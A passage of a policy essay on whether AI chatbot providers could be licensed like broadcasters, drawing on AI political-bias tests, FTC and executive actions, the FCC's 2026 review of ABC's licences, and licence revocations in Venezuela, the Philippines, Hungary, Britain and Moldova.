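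| Give rival candidates equal opportunities | Offer every campaign the same tools on the same terms | Campaigns can also use open-weight models |

Equal opportunities would be the easiest duty to transfer. If a company let one candidate use its model to contact voters, it would have to offer opposing candidates the same model, price and limits. A regulator could check the contracts without judging any political argument.

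A right of reply would be the hardest condition to apply to AI answers. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, describes how Google's model Gemma invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn. She complained at a Senate hearing, and Google disabled consumer access to the model the next day. But most people would never learn what a chatbot had told a stranger about them, and sending them the conversation would violate the stranger's privacy. A duty to fix false claims once someone reports them seems more practical.

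Whether a chatbot meets a contrasting-views duty depends on whether the regulator judges its answers individually or as a group. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 liberal users only the case for a higher minimum wage, and 500 conservative users only the case against it. The 1,000 answers are balanced as a group, but no user has been given both sides. Requiring both sides in every answer would be too strict, because someone who wants help with a speech for rent control has not asked for a speech against it. A more sensible rule would require a balanced answer when a user asks for an explanation of a dispute, and arguments of equal quality when users ask for opposite sides.

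Complaints would also work differently. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit let viewers challenge the renewal of the licence for WLBT, a Mississippi television station that had excluded supporters of racial integration. Anyone in the area could have watched the same programmes. A chatbot user has only one conversation to offer as evidence, and a screenshot may leave out earlier messages that shaped the answer. Campaigners could also use a chatbot to generate thousands of complaints. A regulator would do better to treat a complaint as a reason to test the model than as proof of a violation.

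The regulator could test the model by asking it the same political question many times. If 100 of 1,000 answers left out a major opposing argument, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%. That is precise enough for most purposes and costs little. But the result would apply only to that question, that wording and that version of the model, and the test would not measure the effect of a user's history. A sample of real conversations would be more realistic but would intrude more on users' privacy.

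Balance is also the wrong standard when one side is factually wrong. People can reasonably disagree about whether schools should require vaccinations, but a chatbot should not give the claim that vaccines cause autism the same weight as the evidence against it. In 2018 Ofcom found that BBC radio had broken its accuracy rule by failing to challenge false claims about climate change from Lord Lawson, a former chancellor. Many disputes, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, are less clear. Kuenzler and Schmid also point out that selective facts can favour one side, so a chatbot could mislead even if everything it said was accurate. Under a licence, the regulator would have to decide which questions were settled, and its political superiors might want a particular answer.

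### Tests of political even-handedness

Researchers at first tested models' political views with questionnaires designed for people. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that this method was unreliable. Models gave different answers when the questions were reworded or when they no longer had to pick an option.

Newer tests use pairs of requests, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and an essay for a Republican one. Anthropic published one such test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth and quality, and recorded refusals and mentions of opposing views. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

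Anthropic had an interest in the results, since it wrote the test and its own model, Claude, did the grading. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with Claude 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The agreement between models suggests the grading was consistent, but both could share political blind spots.

OpenAI described a different test in October 2025. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from several political positions, and checked whether the model gave its own opinion, inflamed the user's, or covered one side more fully. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, so that figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers. A regulator would need the rate among political conversations alone.

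Another approach is to ask the public. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge political answers from 24 models. People perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Such surveys measure how answers appear to users, which matters for trust, but a licence based on them could penalise a correct answer that many people disliked.

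Voting advice allows a clearer test, since a voter who agrees with a party's programme should be recommended that party. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots gave "clearly biased" advice that favoured parties on the far left and far right. Mchangama cites the warning as an example of officials trying to shape what AI tells people. It does show how easily a consumer warning can become political pressure, but voters also had good reason to want the information.

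None of these tests measures persuasion, and Chen and colleagues found that it can differ between the two sides. A model could therefore write equally good arguments for both parties and still help one of them more.

### Viewpoint conditions without a licence

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 on "woke AI" applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. Developers may not build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the contract may have to pay for removing its model. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025.

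The government has considerable freedom to choose the tools its own staff use, but less power over speech outside the contract. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups that used federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In practice, though, a company may find it easier to sell everyone the version it made for the government.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried to use consumer law the same month. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank five presidents on antisemitism. He called the answers deeply misleading and demanded many internal documents. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so it is a poor basis for a deception case.

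Two law professors told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech. One of the professors, Evelyn Douek, added that the rule might not matter if the companies preferred to appease officials.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has proposed a broader version of Bailey's theory. An executive order of December 2025 had directed it to explain how that ban applies when state laws make developers alter their models' outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft. The draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), argues that a company may deceive consumers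 if it steers answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do.

Under the FTC's proposal, a company could avoid a violation by telling users about its aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). That seems a reasonable demand when a chatbot has secret instructions to promote a policy. But the proposal could also cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers, as Rozen and Godoy reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026).

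The FTC received more than 300 comments on the policy, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, wanted it adopted in full. The group argued that people who see a model advertised as useful and reliable do not expect it to favour liberal positions. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, replied that most chatbots already carry disclosures, so the FTC would struggle to prove deception. The libertarian Cato Institute thought it absurd to judge a model's political answers in the same way as health claims for dietary supplements. Two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the FTC to protect efforts to prevent discrimination.

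Free-speech advocates had a more basic objection. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller (2026) observed in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the draft identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

The draft's choice of examples also made it look partisan. CyberScoop found that the draft's footnotes mentioned Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, more than half a dozen times. The draft did not mention that Elon Musk had publicly intervened in the answers of Grok, his company's chatbot, which was an obvious example of an owner steering a model.

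Comments on the statement closed on 31 July 2026, and in early December it still appeared to be a proposal. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, so the agency would still have to bring a case and prove that a company had deceived people. A licensing authority would have an easier option, since it could keep a complaint on file until the company applied for renewal.

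## Licence renewal as political pressure in the United States

The FCC almost never refuses to renew a television licence, but it can put pressure on a station just by reviewing its licence. A review costs money and can last for years, during which the owner has reason to avoid programmes that might annoy the people deciding the case. In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for renewal years ahead of schedule. A court stopped the review almost seven months later.

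### Why a review can be enough

Licence renewal gives officials leverage over broadcasters partly because the public-interest standard is vague. An engineer can measure whether a station's signal is too strong, but there is no comparable test for whether a comedian's joke serves the public interest. Owners who cannot tell what the standard forbids will tend to avoid broadcasting anything that might violate it.

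The FCC can put a station at a serious disadvantage by demanding that it apply for renewal early. If the FCC cannot find that the station meets the renewal test, it must hold a hearing, where the station normally has to prove its case. If the FCC instead tried to revoke the licence mid-term over the same conduct, the burden of proof would fall on the FCC.

Many owners also need the FCC's approval for sales and mergers. In May 2026 the FCC reminded broadcasters that it considers the public interest when they sell or transfer licences, as well as at renewal. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over the editing of an interview. Later that month the FCC approved Paramount's merger with Skydance, which had promised an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. A company waiting for approval of a merger has an obvious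 reason to avoid a fight with the president, though the timing does not prove that the settlement secured the approval.

### The censorship ban and the renewal test

Section 326 of the Communications Act denies the FCC any "power of censorship" and forbids rules that "interfere with the right of free speech by means of radio communication". The Radio Act of 1927 contained a similar ban.

The renewal test dates from 1996, when Congress added section 309(k). The FCC must renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and avoided serious or repeated violations, even if someone else would run a better station. Before 1996, a rival could apply for the same frequency whenever a licence came up for renewal, and the FCC had to consider the rival's application.

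The 1996 law made most stations much less likely to lose their licences at renewal. But it kept "public interest" as the first part of the test, and regulators had used that standard to judge programmes since the early years of radio.

### Brinkley and Shuler

In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a Kansas station run by John R. Brinkley, who was famous for implanting goat glands in men hoping to recover their virility. On a programme called Medical Question Box, he read out letters from listeners he had never examined, diagnosed them and recommended his own medicines by number. The pharmacists who sold the medicines paid him a share.

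Brinkley argued that the commission was censoring him. In *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), a federal appeals court rejected this argument because the commission had not inspected any programme before broadcast. It had only considered his past conduct, "which is not censorship". This definition is narrow, because a station that wants to keep its licence has to consider how the commission will judge today's programme at the next renewal.

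The decision is easy to defend because Brinkley was endangering patients, but Kansas dealt with that danger more directly by also taking away his medical licence in 1930. Despite both measures, he moved to a powerful station just across the Mexican border and continued to reach American listeners.

The case of Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, was more political. Shuler used his church's station, KGEF, to accuse judges, police and city officials of corruption and to attack Catholics and Jews. He once announced that he would reveal damaging information about an unnamed man unless he received $100, and several people sent money. The commission refused to renew the station's licence in November 1931, and the appeals court upheld the decision the following year, calling it "neither censorship nor previous restraint".

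The Supreme Court had decided *Near v. Minnesota* five months before the commission ruled against Shuler. Minnesota had shut down a newspaper that accused officials of corruption and attacked Jews, and the Court held that the shutdown violated freedom of the press. Shuler's broadcasts were similar, but unlike the newspaper, he needed a licence.

### Complaints under Kennedy and Johnson

In December 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum about the radical right. Among other measures, they suggested that the FCC look into the free airtime stations gave to right-wing speakers and encourage those stations to give opponents the same.

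Democrats later used the Fairness Doctrine against right-wing broadcasters. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the effort in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). Bill Ruder, who had worked in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told him that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" the broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. During the 1964 election campaign, the organisers sent 1,035 letters to stations and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime.

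Martin Firestone, a lawyer who worked on the project, explained in a report to the Democratic National Committee why it was useful. Many small stations carried right-wing programmes because the producers paid cash. Firestone expected the stations to start dropping the programmes if demands for free replies made them "bothersome and burdensome".

Listeners did hear more replies, which was the doctrine's purpose. But Firestone saw the loss of the original programmes as a further benefit, and the Democrats could achieve that without an FCC ruling in their favour.

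### Nixon and the Washington Post

Richard Nixon's administration tried to use renewal more directly. In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House telecommunications office, proposed extending licences from three years to five. In the same speech he said that stations should have to answer at renewal for bias in the network news they carried. This would have pressured the networks, which needed no licence themselves, through the stations that broadcast their programmes.

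On 15 September 1972 the White House taping system recorded Nixon telling aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems". He pointed out that the company owned television stations and would have to renew their licences.

The following January, three groups applied for the licence of the Post company's station in Jacksonville, Florida, and a fourth applied for its Miami station. Some applicants had ties to Nixon, including George Champion, who had raised money for Nixon's campaign in Florida. The recording shows what Nixon wanted but does not prove that he organised the challenges.

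Katharine Graham, the Washington Post's publisher, wrote in her memoir, *Personal History* (1997), that defending the licences cost the company more than $1 million over two and a half years. The company's share price fell by more than half, although the whole stock market was also falling. The Post kept both stations and continued to investigate Watergate, so if the challenges were meant to stop the reporting, they failed. Since 1996, the ban on comparing a station with its rivals has prevented challenges of this kind.

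### WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi

The best argument for a power to withdraw licences is the case of WLBT, a station that promoted racial segregation in an area where about 45% of the population was Black. It gave airtime to segregationists and largely excluded their opponents. In 1955 it cut off a network interview with the civil-rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign blaming cable trouble.

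The FCC received complaints for years and did little about them. In 1964 Everett Parker, a minister in the United Church of Christ, organised volunteers to monitor the station for a week. The church and two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, then asked the FCC to refuse renewal. The FCC would not let them take part and renewed the licence for one year. After the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1966 that viewers had a right to be heard, the FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again, for three years.

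In 1969 the court cancelled that renewal. Judge Warren Burger found that the FCC had treated the viewers as opponents instead of allies in protecting the public, and he thought the hearing record was beyond repair. The court told the FCC to invite new applicants for the licence. A nonprofit group with Black and white directors took over the station in 1971 and appointed a Black general manager, William Dilday.

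Probably no other remedy would have worked as well. A fine would have left the same people in charge, and a Black family in Jackson could not have started a competing station without a frequency. The case also has little in common with Nixon's threats, because viewers brought the challenge, with evidence of the station's conduct over many years, and a court had to force a reluctant regulator to act.

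But the power is the same in both situations. In May 2026, while the FCC was reviewing ABC's licences, it issued a notice to broadcasters that quoted the 1969 ruling on WLBT, which described broadcasters as "temporary permittees" of a public resource.

### The review of ABC's stations

The ABC case began with an employment investigation. In March 2025 Brendan Carr, whom Trump had made chairman of the FCC, told ABC's owner, Disney, that the agency was examining whether the company's diversity programmes discriminated by race or sex. According to the FCC's main brief in the case, *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), the agency sent Disney questions in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Disney answered the second set on 21 April 2026.

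Meanwhile, Carr wanted the equal-time rule to apply to ABC's *The View*, but ABC (2026) relied on an earlier exemption. The dispute could matter at renewal because the 1996 test counts violations. If the FCC decided that the exemption did not cover the show, interviews that ABC had considered lawful might count against its stations.

The other dispute concerned Jimmy Kimmel, ABC's late-night host. In September 2025, after Kimmel commented on the reaction to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could take action on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do. Nexstar, which needed FCC approval for a takeover, announced that its ABC affiliates would stop carrying the show. ABC suspended Kimmel the same day and brought him back within a week.

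On 27 April 2026 Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal over another joke. The next day the FCC (2026) ordered ABC's eight stations to file for renewal within 30 days. The three-paragraph order cites a rule that lets the agency demand early renewal when this is "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation, but it does not identify any missing document or explain why a renewal application would help to obtain one.

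ABC's station licences still had between two and a half and just over five years to run, according to its later complaint (ABC, 2026). The Philadelphia station was less than three years into its eight-year term. The Knight Institute's *Institute Files Joint Comment to FCC on Early License Renewal Order* calls the FCC's demand for early renewal the first in more than 50 years, but the FCC had made one of another company, Bridge News, the day before. Broadcast Law Blog reports that the FCC suspected unauthorised changes of control at that company's small stations. The Knight Institute's further claim that the FCC had never before demanded early renewal from all of a network's own stations is better supported.

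The ABC stations applied for renewal on 28 May. That day the FCC's website showed their licences as expired, and the agency then restored the original dates, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Returns ABC TV Licenses to Original Dates After Mixup* (2026). Disney said the FCC had attributed the change to a "technical maneuver" for processing early applications.

The FCC also published its notice to all broadcasters on 28 May, calling a licence a "privilege" and listing early renewal among the steps it could take against a station that failed to serve the public. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026) quotes the closing warning that the FCC could give the privilege to "someone else that will fulfill that duty". The notice created no new rules, but every station owner could now see what was happening to ABC.

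During the review, the FCC received six petitions against renewal, hundreds of detailed submissions and more than 150,000 short comments, most of them in ABC's favour. ABC's stations had asked viewers on air to write in.

ABC and Disney sued on 18 August, arguing that the FCC was retaliating against them for protected speech. They said that while the licences were at risk, ABC could not ignore the consequences of a decision that might anger the administration. One of their examples was ABC's decision about a prime-time address Trump gave on 16 July.

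### The FCC's defence

The FCC first argued that ABC had gone to the wrong court. Congress requires challenges to FCC licensing decisions to be filed in the appeals courts, so in the agency's view ABC had to wait for a final decision and then go to the D.C. Circuit. If the FCC took unreasonably long, ABC could ask that court to intervene.

The factual dispute was over whether the FCC demanded early renewal because it objected to ABC's speech. ABC had to show that the FCC would not have done so otherwise. The FCC replied that its investigation had started months before Carr's first comments about *The View* and Kimmel, and that Disney had failed to give complete answers. A renewal proceeding would allow public comment and, if necessary, a hearing at which the FCC could get more evidence. Carr had also discussed early renewals publicly in March 2026, several weeks before the joke that angered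 Trump.

The dates make it unlikely that Kimmel caused the original investigation. They are less helpful in explaining why, 13 months later, the FCC turned to a procedure it had hardly used for decades. The order came one week after Disney's answer and one day after Trump's demand, so either could have prompted it. But FCC staff did not send Disney their 11-page account of the faults in its answer until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. The agency could also have tried to subpoena the documents.

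Free Press, a group that opposed the review, compared ABC's treatment with that of Sinclair, another large station owner. In 2025 Sinclair agreed to pay $100,000 to settle a race discrimination case brought by the federal employment agency, and the FCC did not demand early renewal of its licences. The comparison is imperfect, because the FCC was investigating policies across all of Disney, but it suggests that alleged discrimination did not usually lead the FCC to demand early renewal.

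The FCC also said the review did ABC little harm. By law, a station can keep broadcasting while its renewal is pending, and its licence lasts until the courts have finished with the case, even if renewal is refused. Disney had annual revenue of $94 billion, so the agency doubted that an investigation would frighten the company into silence.

### The injunction

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington temporarily blocked the review in a 45-page ruling, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*. (*FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) wrongly places her on the appeals court.) She also refused to dismiss the lawsuit, as Lindsay (2026) reports in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, so she did not accept the argument that ABC had sued in the wrong court.

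AliKhan concluded that ABC was likely to win and wrote, "This is not a close case." Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) quotes her calling the possible loss of the licences "existential" and finding the risk "sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". This largely answers the FCC's point about Disney's wealth, since even a company that can easily pay its lawyers cannot buy a replacement for eight lost frequencies.

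AliKhan found that ABC had shown enough at this stage about the cause of the review, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). She wrote that Carr had "taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders" (quoted in Butts). The finding is preliminary, and the FCC can still contest it at trial.

ABC had also asked the judge to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" that would coerce it into changing its programmes. She refused because ABC had not specified what future threats it might face, as Kunzelman and Bedayn (2026) report in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*. Carr can therefore still criticise ABC in public and remind it of its duties. An FCC spokesperson called the decision to grant the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law", and by 30 November Carr had said the agency would appeal.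 In early December the injunction still appeared to be in force.

### Whether the courts are protection enough

Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, said the ruling showed that the FCC was "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged". Some evidence supports this view. ABC's stations never went off the air, Kimmel was still the network's late-night host in November, and the judge did not find the case difficult.

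But the review had lasted 211 days by then. ABC waited 112 days before suing, and the court took the other 99. ABC had asked for a hearing within a week, but AliKhan agreed with the government that the matter was not so urgent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*. By October a lawyer for ABC was telling her that the network had its "head on a guillotine", as CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reports.

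Nobody can say exactly how those months affected ABC's programmes. The FCC called any effects on ABC's speech minimal and self-inflicted, and ABC could hardly document the jokes its writers had left out. The burden of the process is easier to see, and *The Process Is The Punishment* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion of the case among law professors, is named after it. Gomez (2026) had warned in April that the review could take years.

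The ruling will be less useful to companies with fewer resources. A small station owner who received the May notice would have to pay for a similar lawsuit, and might reasonably decide that it was cheaper to tone down a talk show. The injunction also does not remove the pressure from ABC permanently. The licence of its station in Durham, North Carolina, expires in December 2028, before Trump's term ends, so the station will have to apply to the FCC again through the ordinary renewal process.

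### Renewal for an AI provider

A chatbot provider could be easier to pressure than a television company. ABC's licences expire on different dates between 2028 and 2031, so the FCC had to require early renewal applications for all of them to threaten the whole group. A chatbot provider would probably have one licence for one national service, so every renewal would put its entire business in that country at risk.

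An AI provider could also need permission far more often than a television station. Suppose an AI licence lasted four years, the regulator had to approve every major update, and the provider released one every three months. Over eight years, the provider would need two renewals and 32 update approvals, while a television station would need one renewal.

Requiring approval for updates would also weaken the protection that the FCC emphasised in the ABC case. A station can change its programmes every day without approval while its renewal is pending, but an AI provider waiting for a decision on an update could not release the new model, though it could continue to offer the old one. If the regulator approved competitors' updates in the meantime, the company could lose many of its customers through the delay alone, and it might have no refusal to challenge in court.

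Federal contracts, which already include the neutrality conditions in Trump's "woke AI" order, would give officials further leverage. A company that needed both a licence and government customers would have two reasons to make its chatbot more favourable to the administration, and no official would have to threaten the company openly.

The company might also find it harder than ABC did to prove retaliation. Trump and Carr had repeatedly criticised ABC in public, which gave the judge plenty of evidence of motive. A more discreet regulator could ask for another persuasion test with different topics, then question the results and ask for a third. Each request might look reasonable because results vary so much by topic.

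AI companies would have some advantages too. The FCC relied on cases about scarce frequencies, which would not apply to them. A published persuasion threshold would also protect them if it were the only test for renewal. If Congress added a general duty to serve the public, the threshold would still determine which companies needed a licence, but it would do little to protect licence holders.

Congress could reduce the pressure further by fixing renewal dates in advance, requiring the regulator to prove any objection, and allowing companies to sue before a final decision. It could also treat an update as approved unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days. But that would be too short to test whether the updated model's effect on opinion lasted a month, so Congress would have to choose between protecting companies from delay and giving the regulator better evidence.

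## Licence decisions in other countries, and what restrained them

A judge stopped the review of ABC's licences while its stations were still on the air. Broadcasters critical of the government in Venezuela, the Philippines and Hungary lost their frequencies, and those that won in court did so only years later. British and Moldovan regulators have also withdrawn licences, on grounds that are easier to defend. These cases suggest how much of the danger comes from licensing itself and how much from the design of the regulator.

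| Broadcaster | Who decided | Formal reason | What the audience had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCTV, Venezuela, 2007 | The government | Support for a coup, and the need for a public-service channel | A cable version until 2010 |
| ABS-CBN, Philippines, 2020 | A committee of the House of Representatives | Alleged tax and ownership violations, among others | Cable and internet, later airtime on other channels |
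| Klubrádió, Hungary, 2021 | The Media Council | Missing reports, then faults in a tender bid | An internet stream |
| CGTN, Britain, 2021 | Ofcom | The licence holder did not control the programmes | The channel's website |
| RT, Britain, 2022 | Ofcom | The owner was not "fit and proper" | No television signal, which EU sanctions had already cut off |
| NIT, Moldova, 2012 | The Audiovisual Coordinating Council | Repeated one-sided news | A website and YouTube channel until 2014 |

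### Three critical stations

In December 2006 President Hugo Chávez announced that Venezuela would not renew the licence of RCTV, the country's oldest channel, when it expired in May 2007. *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (Stabroek News, 2015) reports that his government accused the channel of backing a brief coup against him in 2002. By letting the licence expire, the government avoided having to prove that accusation in court. The state channel TVES took over RCTV's frequency and equipment. According to PanAm Post (2015), Venezuela's Supreme Court ruled that the government could take the equipment without compensation.

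The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the case in 2015, eight years after the closure. It accepted that states may regulate broadcast licences and that RCTV had no right to automatic renewal, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Granier v. Venezuela* (2017). But Media Defence's *Inter-American court orders RCTV reinstatement* reports that the judges concluded the government's real aim was to "silence critics". They also found that officials had deliberately ignored the renewal procedure in Venezuelan law, according to Observacom. The court ordered Venezuela to restore the licence until it had held a fair competition for the frequency. Within days, Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the ruling unenforceable.

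The Philippine system gives licence decisions to politicians, because a broadcaster needs a franchise that Congress grants by passing a law. The 25-year franchise of ABS-CBN, the largest network, expired on 4 May 2020. President Rodrigo Duterte had repeatedly threatened to block its renewal and complained that the network had not aired his campaign advertisements. According to ABS-CBN News' *House committee denies ABS-CBN a new franchise*, renewal bills had been stuck in the House since 2014. The telecommunications regulator ordered the network off the air the day after the franchise expired, although it had let other networks continue broadcasting while they applied for new franchises.

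In July the House committee voted 70–11 against renewing ABS-CBN's franchise. Reportr (2020) quotes the committee's working group, which called the decision "a denial of a privilege granted by the State" and said it had nothing to do with press freedom. The student newspaper Atenews (2020) described the allegations of tax evasion and foreign ownership as already debunked. The Supreme Court dismissed ABS-CBN's challenge to the shutdown order as moot because the House had since refused the franchise (*SC dismisses ABS-CBN case vs NTC’s cease and desist order*). According to Vera Files, the closure displaced more than 11,000 workers. In 2022 the regulator gave ABS-CBN's old frequencies to a company owned by Manuel Villar, a billionaire whose son had served in Duterte's cabinet.

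Hungary's case is the closest of the three to what an AI licensing law might create, because the country had a specialised regulator and precise written rules. Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station that gave airtime to the opposition, had twice broken a rule requiring monthly reports on its broadcasting quotas. Hungarian law barred licence renewal after any repeated infringement, even a minor one that the station had already corrected and paid a penalty for.

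The Media Council then held a tender for the frequency and declared Klubrádió's bid invalid. Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) reports that the council objected to a missing programme description and a five-minute difference between two forms. The council also objected to the station's five years of negative net worth, although the call for tenders had set no condition on net worth. Klubrádió left the FM band in February 2021.

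The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, and won on 26 February 2026. According to the court's summary, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), the judges found both decisions disproportionate and a violation of freedom of expression. The council had also taken far longer than the permitted six weeks to decide on renewal, and had started the tender too late to finish it before the licence expired. Hungary argued that it had not silenced Klubrádió, which was still streaming online, but the judges gave more weight to the audience and business model the station had lost.

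Klubrádió did not get its frequency back even after this victory. Viktor Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, and in October the Media Council's new chair, Gábor Polyák, apologised to the station. But he offered it only a chance to compete in a new tender (Molnár, 2026, *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól*). András Arató, who heads Klubrádió's board, replied that if the station lost, Hungary would have failed to carry out the judgment. Polyák disagreed, and he had a reasonable point, since giving a frequency to a favoured station would also be unfair to its competitors. He expects the winner to start broadcasting around the middle of 2027 (Ancsy, 2026, *Három fővárosi rádiós frekvenciát pályáztathat a közeljövőben a médiatanács*). By then Klubrádió will have been off the FM band for more than six years.

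### Britain and the state channels

British law bars political bodies from holding broadcast licences. In February 2021 Ofcom found that the company licensed to broadcast CGTN, a Chinese state channel, had no control over its programmes. CGTN proposed transferring the licence to another company, but Ofcom concluded that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that one. A week later China banned BBC World News. CGTN soon returned to European satellites because the French regulator accepted in March that the channel came under French jurisdiction.

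Ofcom revoked the licence of RT, a Russian state channel, on 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It cited RT's state funding, new Russian laws that criminalised independent reporting on the war, and 29 open investigations into the impartiality of RT's news. It had already fined RT £200,000 in 2019 for seven breaches of the impartiality rules, and the courts had upheld the fine.

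The CGTN decision is the easier of the two to defend. Ofcom applied an ownership rule that covered every licence holder, and did not have to judge any programme. The "fit and proper" test it applied to RT is much vaguer. Ofcom also acted against RT before finishing the 29 investigations, and the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had written to it about RT the day before the invasion. Her letter resembles the pressure that the judge in the ABC case found unacceptable, though it does not prove that Ofcom followed her wishes.

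An AI law could copy the ownership rule and refuse licences to chatbots that a government or party controls. To apply it, officials would need company records instead of persuasion experiments. But the rule would do nothing about an equally persuasive chatbot that was privately owned.

### One-sided news in Moldova

NIT was one of five national television channels in Moldova and favoured the Communists, who had become the only opposition party in parliament. The law required news bulletins to be politically balanced. The European Court of Human Rights' *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022) describes how the regulator monitored the main bulletins of the national channels and one radio station for five days in 2012. NIT spent more than 92 minutes on the governing alliance, of which eight seconds were neutral and the rest negative. It gave the Communists about 41 minutes, of which 44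 seconds were negative. Its news compared one of the alliance's leaders to Hitler and gave the people it attacked no chance to reply.

The regulator had already punished NIT eleven times between 2009 and 2011. The penalties included public warnings, fines of about €330, bans on advertising and a five-day suspension. The courts later overturned three of them on procedural grounds. In April 2012 the regulator revoked the licence by seven votes to one. The member who voted against accused the others of silently following political instructions.

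The European Court upheld the revocation by 14 votes to three. It asked whether the revocation had a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, whether the reasons were relevant and sufficient, and whether the penalty was proportionate. States have a wide choice of methods for keeping broadcasting diverse, but the Court examines a decision more strictly when the penalty is severe. It also wanted effective safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

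The court considered internal pluralism, the range of views within one channel, together with external pluralism, the range of views across channels. A one-sided channel can therefore be acceptable if others make up for it. The judges still accepted Moldova's strict rule because the country had few national frequencies and a recent history of state control over television. They also took into account the earlier penalties, the chance to go to court and NIT's right to apply for a new licence after a year.

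The three dissenting judges agreed that NIT's news was biased. In their opinion, Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli (2022), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli*, objected mainly to the procedure. Five days of monitoring could reflect the events of one unusual week. NIT received no warning that it might lose its licence, and it was off the air within 24 hours of the decision. The dissenters would allow a regulator to revoke a licence for political bias only if it:

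- found sustained bias over an extended period;
- had first imposed gradually increasing penalties and a final warning;
- gave the broadcaster a chance to seek prompt court review and a suspension of the decision, unless there was a serious and imminent threat to a major state interest.

The dissenters also pointed out that NIT seemed to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the opposition party. Enforcing balance on that one channel probably made Moldovan television as a whole less balanced. The same could happen if a regulator removed the only popular chatbot that argued against the government's position.

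The majority thought it important that NIT could continue online, although the channel told the court that it never regained its former audience there. A chatbot provider that lost its licence would have no second medium to move to, because the licence would cover the internet service itself. A court that followed either European ruling should therefore see the loss as a more severe penalty.

### India's two-week permission rule

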